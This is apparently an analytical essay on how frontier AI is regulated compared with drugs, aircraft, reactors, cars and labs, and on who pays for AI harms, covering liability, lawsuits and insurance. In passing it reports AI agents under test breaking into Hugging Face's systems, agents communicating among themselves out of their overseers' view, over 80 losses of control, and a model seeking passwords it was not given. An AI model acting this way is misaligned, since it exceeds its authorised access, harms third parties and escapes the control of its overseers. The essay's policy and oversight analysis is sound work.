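| | What must the company show? | Is there a number? | Who runs the tests? | Who can refuse? | What happens afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Safety and benefit for a stated use | No single one for safety | The company, under plans the FDA has reviewed | The FDA, before human trials and again before sale | Side-effect reports, more trials, possible withdrawal |
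| Aircraft | The design meets safety standards | About one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | The manufacturer, with some employees acting for the FAA | The FAA | Accident investigation, possible grounding |
| Nuclear plants | Adequate protection of the public | Core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, as a benchmark | The applicant, with NRC review | The NRC | Inspectors on site, possible shutdown |
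| Cars | Compliance with federal standards | Limits in individual standards | The manufacturer; NHTSA checks some vehicles | Nobody before sale | Defect reports and recalls |
| High-containment laboratories | Containment that suits the organism and the work | No target for escapes | The laboratory, with federal inspections for listed agents | A local committee; federal agencies for listed agents | Compulsory reports, possible suspension |
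| Frontier AI | Mainly that the company followed its own framework; the EU also requires evaluation | No agreed one | The developer, with some outside evaluators | Normally only the developer | Some incident reports; the developer can withdraw a hosted model |

Of the four industries, cars are regulated most like frontier AI. The company judges its own product and sells it, and the government mostly acts afterwards. But carmakers have to meet federal standards, while California holds AI developers to standards they write themselves. That is closer to how the car industry worked before federal standards took effect in 1968, except that AI developers must also publish safety plans. Europe goes somewhat further because the AI Office can examine a model and demand changes, though developers still define their own risk tiers.

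Frontier AI lacks five things that at least some of the older industries have. The first is an agreed standard. An AI regulator could define the result that a developer must establish and let the developer propose the tests. This would address the objection, which developers often raise, that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. The FAA similarly will consider methods other than the ones it describes, as long as the manufacturer can show that they satisfy the regulation.

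AI also lacks a complete numerical target. California's law defines a catastrophe by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage, and OpenAI's framework defines severe harm in a similar way. Neither gives an acceptable probability for such harm, whereas aviation has one for each level of harm.

Setting such a number would be easy, but showing that a model meets it would be very hard. Suppose a model fails to refuse one dangerous request in 1,000, and a classifier also misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one dangerous request in a million gets past both, but if the same disguise works against both, as many as one in 1,000 might. Developers seldom know how much their safeguards' weaknesses overlap, so a strict target would mostly encourage false precision. The NRC's approach, which uses the number to judge whether the rules are strict enough rather than as a pass mark,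 seems more suitable for now. Regulators of drugs and laboratories manage without such a number.

No one outside an AI company has a regular power to block a model's release, except that China can keep a public chatbot off the market, mostly because of what it tells users. The US government's actions against Fable 5 had some of the effect of grounding an aircraft, but there were no published standards and no investigation that others could check. Cars don't need approval before sale either, but a defective car can't kill as many people as a reactor could, or perhaps a very capable model.

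More surprisingly, nobody outside the developer has to approve a dangerous test. The FDA reviews a drug's first human trial because volunteers could be hurt long before there is anything to sell, and laboratories need permission for some experiments. But an AI developer can turn off a model's safeguards and set it to hack without asking anyone. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened at this stage. A 30-day review of every test would be unworkable, but an inspector could approve the test environment once and check it again after major changes, much as the government registers laboratories.

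Finally, no independent body has to investigate an AI accident. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA, investigates aviation accidents. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack worked within limits that OpenAI set. Compulsory investigation is probably the easiest of the five to adopt, because it would not delay any release and investigators can establish what happened in one case without a complete theory of how models fail.

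### Does the comparison hold?

The most popular comparison is with drugs. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug". In May, Trump abandoned a draft order that provided for a 90-day review, and the order he eventually signed cut this to 30 days. The article supports compulsory review but acknowledges that drug regulation is an imperfect fit for AI. A drug has a known formula, while a model's behaviour depends on later training, what users ask and the other systems it connects to.

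Like an AI model, a drug doesn't have an entirely fixed use, since doctors can prescribe it for conditions the FDA never considered. The agency therefore approves the drug for stated uses and requires warnings. A regulator could similarly approve a model for certain users or with certain tools. Anthropic already does something similar by giving the public one model, Fable, and vetted organisations another, Mythos. But a model has far more possible uses than a drug, and no prescribing doctor stands between it and the user.

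The pace of change is a more serious problem. Developers release new models every few weeks, and further training can alter a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Boeing's engineers could at least have listed MCAS among the differences from the previous 737. An AI developer can list the changes to its training data, but can't trace each one to its effects. Assessing a new model by comparison with the last one is therefore riskier than amending an aircraft's certificate, which itself went badly wrong with the 737 MAX.

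The chance that a model will fail is also hard to calculate. Engineers know how metal cracks and how often a pump breaks, but the chance of a jailbreak depends on people who are looking for one. Nuclear regulators faced a milder version of this problem. In 1980, their advisers proposed separate limits for preventing accidents and for reducing the damage, partly because sabotage and earthquakes made it hard to show that a meltdown was extremely unlikely. A developer that can't prove its safeguards will hold could likewise limit how many people can use the model and how much it can access.

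Just Security argues that cybersecurity is the best place to begin, because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't. A success shows that the model can exploit the flaw, but a failure may mean only that it needed more time. In ExploitGym, one model kept solving tasks when the time limit was extended. A compulsory threshold is still more practical for cybersecurity than for weapons, but a score below it wouldn't prove that a model was safe.

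History supports defenders of stricter rules when they say that regulation needn't wait for mature science. Regulators licensed reactors for years before anyone could calculate the probability of an accident. According to the NRC history, they assumed the worst, calculated an upper limit on the harm and required containment. They could calculate that limit because a reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, but nobody can calculate the most damage an AI model could do. The lack of a limit makes the science of AI safety less ready for a licensing system than reactor physics was in the 1950s, but it is also a reason to be more careful about containment.

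### What would strict approval cost?

The three phases of drug trials can take up to about seven years, and patients who might have benefited from the drug have to wait. A frontier model tested on that schedule would be obsolete long before its release.

People often cite nuclear licensing as a warning against excessive caution. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes an order that gave the NRC fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a licence to build and operate a reactor. In March 2026, the NRC completed a new licensing rule for all types of reactor. According to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), officials expect it to cut reviews to 18 months or less and possibly halve the cost of applying. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the rules for licensing hearings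 from May.

The reform also addressed a problem with the NRC's older rules. The NRC explains that they assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to keep asking for exemptions. AI regulators could easily repeat this problem. Detailed rules for today's language models might fit later AI systems just as badly, and would favour large companies that can afford the lawyers.

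Supporters of faster reactor licensing can't yet show that it is equally safe. The NRC describes itself as "built for speed without sacrificing safety" (NRC, 2026), but that is the agency's own judgement after one year, and a reactor operates for decades. Even an 18-month review would be far too slow for AI, because the ExploitGym score of Anthropic's best model rose about tenfold in less than nine months.

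The harm caused by delay is a good argument against putting every model through drug-style approval, but a much weaker one against strict rules where mistakes are hard to reverse. A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, faster than any car recall, so there is a reasonable case for letting most hosted models go on sale and correcting problems afterwards. But a developer can't recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or undo a break-in that happened during a test. Releasing open weights and running such tests are more like giving a new drug to its first volunteers, and a requirement for outside permission would be easiest to justify for these two steps.

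## Who pays when a model, or a test of one, causes harm?

An AI developer in the United States doesn't need permission to run a dangerous test, so liability for the damage is one of the few outside pressures on it to be careful. The strength of that pressure depends on who can sue, what they have to prove, and whether the developer has enough money to pay.

### Three ways to make someone pay

Under the law of negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm that it could have foreseen. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. In its modern form, a company should take a precaution if:

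B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it lowers the probability of an accident, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose live monitoring of a hacking test costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.2%. The monitoring prevents an expected loss of $4 million, twice its cost, so skipping it would be negligent. A developer that took every worthwhile precaution owes nothing, even if the accident happens. A negligence rule gives a company reason to run the tests a court would expect, but little reason to invent better ones.

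Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. It therefore has a reason to run any test that prevents enough accidents, whether or not its competitors run it. But victims still have to show a defect, and when they blame the design, many American courts ask whether a safer design was reasonable, which is much like the question in a negligence case. Courts also have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned flaws in the app rather than the ideas in its conversations.

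Compulsory insurance ensures there is money to pay victims. It also gives insurers a reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more, provided they can tell which are careless.

### Reactors, a catheter and an injected drug

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settles in advance who pays for a nuclear reactor accident in the United States. The operator of a large plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, or roughly $16 billion in total across about 95 reactors. The insurance covers anyone legally responsible, including suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company's equipment failed. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators give up most of their defences, and victims don't have to prove negligence.

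In return, the companies owe nothing beyond the pool, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining damages. Critics call this cap a subsidy, since the public carries the risk of the worst accidents. But the pool gives each operator a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants. A similar pool for AI would be small. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each owed $166 million, they would raise about $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic property damage under California's definition.

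Government approval can also affect whether victims may sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure. The FDA had approved the device after a full review, and the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the patient could not argue under state law that the design or label should have been safer. Congress had expressly barred states from adding their own safety requirements for medical devices. In 1996, however, the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared because it was similar to an older one. Those reviews averaged about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full review.

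The Court reached a different result for drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Court ruled 6–3 that she could sue over its inadequate warning. The drug law has no clause like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. The trial record included at least 20 earlier amputations after injections of the drug.

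No AI developer is protected from lawsuits as Medtronic was, because no federal agency approves models. If Congress created such an agency, it would have to decide whether approval should block lawsuits. The device cases suggest that approval should do so only if it follows a thorough review, and not if the agency approved a model merely because it resembled the previous one.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

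Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI over the July break-in, but had not done so when others began suing. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Instead of cash, he asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports.

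Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers, or causing others to access them, without permission. That section lets the owner of a hacked computer sue for losses. LASST doesn't own one, so it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets anyone who has lost money or property through an unlawful business practice ask a court to stop the practice.

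LASST claims as its loss the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which lends the argument some support. Private plaintiffs can't get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST asks for an injunction against further unauthorised access by OpenAI or its agents.

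OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the agents acted on their own. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still raise other defences, including causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. Shared blame could matter in the cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta, where an outside testing firm was involved.

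LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges employees or officers either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. LASST points out that OpenAI disabled safeguards and gave agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests after the July outage supports LASST's case, but the leaders in charge did not yet know that the agents had been communicating. Some agents wrote that they were hacking a real company, so the court may have to decide whether that counts as the company's knowledge if no employee was aware of it.

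California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second lawsuit on 16 November, following his investigation. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack foreseeable in its complaint and cites OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control over its agents in testing. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation.

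How the court counts violations could matter more than the rate per violation. At $2,500 each, eighty incidents would cost OpenAI $200,000, while the roughly 17,600 automated actions in the attack would cost $44 million. If the court counted each person OpenAI misled, and that included a million Californians, the total would be $2.5 billion.

A public nuisance claim is less certain to succeed. Public nuisance traditionally covers harms such as a blocked road or a polluted river, and states have had mixed results applying it to products. Three paint companies paid $305 million in 2019 to settle a California case over lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021. The attack on Hugging Face harmed one company directly, so the 80 incidents are useful to California because it has to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the wider public.

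Both lawsuits are at an early stage. OpenAI calls LASST's case "completely without merit" and says the state has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. In mid-November, Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) found no report of a ruling in the state's case or a court response from OpenAI.

Florida's lawsuit makes a wider range of legal claims. The state sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over harm it attributes to ChatGPT, including a teenager's suicide and a mass shooting. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. In a separate case over the same shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT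 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is more likely to succeed when a customer commits the crime than when the developer's own agents do.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems, whether they run on the user's computer or the developer's servers. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

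Liability under the directive is strict. A person can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A developer isn't liable for a product that it never placed on the market. Hugging Face could not have claimed under these rules, because it is a company and because most of the agents ran on an internal prototype.

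| What happens | Main obstacle in the United States | Does the EU directive help? |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype under test breaks into a company | Proving that the developer acted knowingly, or recovering purely financial losses in negligence | No |
| A released agent deletes someone's family photos | The terms the user accepted; whether software is a product | Yes, for the financial loss |
| A released agent deletes a firm's customer database | Limits on liability in the firm's contract | No |
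| A criminal gets around a model's safeguards and injures people | Whether the developer had a duty to prevent the crime | Possibly, if weak safeguards made the model defective |

The directive's rules on evidence could be its most important contribution to AI cases. Normally, a victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is very hard when the developer holds all the test results. Under the directive, a person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose the evidence it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

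Courts also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. They can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, so it also benefits from good test records.

Under the state-of-the-art defence, a developer can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the knowledge available in the field, so a developer can't rely on having run few tests itself. That standard also applies while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts its model keeps that control after release, so it would have to keep up with newly published jailbreaks. Member states can restrict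 the defence, so the same model may face different rules in different countries.

The directive doesn't let a developer reduce what it owes a victim just because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. This gives developers a strong reason to test safeguards against deliberate attack. It is still unclear how courts will treat a model's words, because the directive doesn't count information itself as a product. A claim over an agent's actions should be easier than one over a chatbot's bad advice.

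### Test records as evidence

A safety framework or system card can help either side in court. A developer can use it to show that it looked for the danger, brought in outside evaluators and fixed what they found. The victim's lawyers can use the same document to show that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

The best-known example of the second use is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California case about the Ford Pinto. Ford's crash tests had shown that a rear impact could rupture the car's fuel tank, but Ford hadn't acted on the results, even though cheap changes would have made the car safer. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a company instead of compensating the victim. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced amount.

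An AI developer could face a similar argument. Anthropic's system card, for example, disclosed that Mythos 5.1 tended to seek passwords it hadn't been given. If the model later broke into someone's account, the victim could quote the card to show that Anthropic foresaw the problem. Anthropic could reply that it had measured the behaviour, monitored for it and warned users. The outcome would probably depend on whether a reasonable company would have delayed the release, and a good record of why Anthropic chose not to would help its defence.

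Following the industry's usual practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held a tugboat company responsible for losing barges in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, over which the crews would have heard the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could reason the same way about live monitoring of hacking tests, which was uncommon before July 2026 but neither expensive nor technically difficult.

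A company's own policy doesn't usually set the legal standard of care, though lawyers can use a breach of it as evidence. Written warnings from staff can be even more useful to plaintiffs. For example, the emails in which OpenAI employees complained about poor monitoring could harm the company more in court than anything in a system card.

### Will insurers cover it?

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. A business's ordinary policy may therefore no longer cover mistakes made by an AI agent it uses. But some insurers sell separate cover for AI. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from Armilla, a start-up that tests a customer's AI system before insuring it and pays if the system's performance later falls too far.

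Insurers' main difficulty is that many customers use the same few models. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $100 million, and would rarely see more than 130. If one flaw in a shared model causes all the losses, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. It would need far more capital to survive the second case.

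In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. Anthropic also tells investors that more testing could delay or prevent a release and so harm its competitive position.

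Anthropic warns in its prospectus that agents acting for users could expose it to ordinary legal claims that are large and unpredictable. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company is unsure who is responsible for an agent's actions and how far contracts will protect it. Investors can sue over an important omission, so a prospectus normally lists every risk the lawyers can think of, and the warnings don't show that Anthropic expects to lose such cases. But they would make it hard for the company to argue later that such cases were unforeseeable.

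### Can the threat of damages prevent a catastrophe?

Supporters of liability argue that developers know their models better than any regulator does. If developers have to pay for harm, they can decide which tests are worth running, and the government doesn't have to update a list of required tests every few months. Liability can also apply to dangerous tests inside the company, which most release rules don't cover. It probably works best for harms like the Hugging Face break-in, which are large enough to justify a lawsuit but small enough for the developer to pay for.

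The argument is weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one-tenth of a percentage point. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so the precaution saves it only $50 million in expected damages. A purely self-interested company would spend no more than a twentieth of what the precaution is worth to society. It might spend even less if it expected the disaster to throw the courts or the government into chaos.

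Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a way around this in 2024. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had been risking a much larger one that it could never pay for. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the idea well because it did limited damage but revealed a serious failure of containment. But the Supreme Court has said punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, punitive damages would normally be limited to $45 million, however great the danger had been. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, but insurers would have to be willing to sell it.

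Liability may also discourage companies from looking for problems or publishing what they find. LASST took much of its account of the attack from OpenAI's technical report and from the METR investigation that OpenAI allowed. A company watching this case could conclude that it should publish less and run internal investigations through its lawyers, who can often keep them confidential. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoena mostly with public information and redacted documents, which suggests that the company had already become guarded.

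This is a real drawback, but not testing is risky for a developer too. A court can treat a failure to test as negligence, and in Europe a developer that refuses to disclose evidence can face a presumption that its product was defective. American aviation law has a more precise solution. It bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages but lets them use the underlying facts, so investigators can say what went wrong without deciding who pays. Legislators could give the same protection to an independent investigation of an AI accident while leaving the developer's own test records open to the court.
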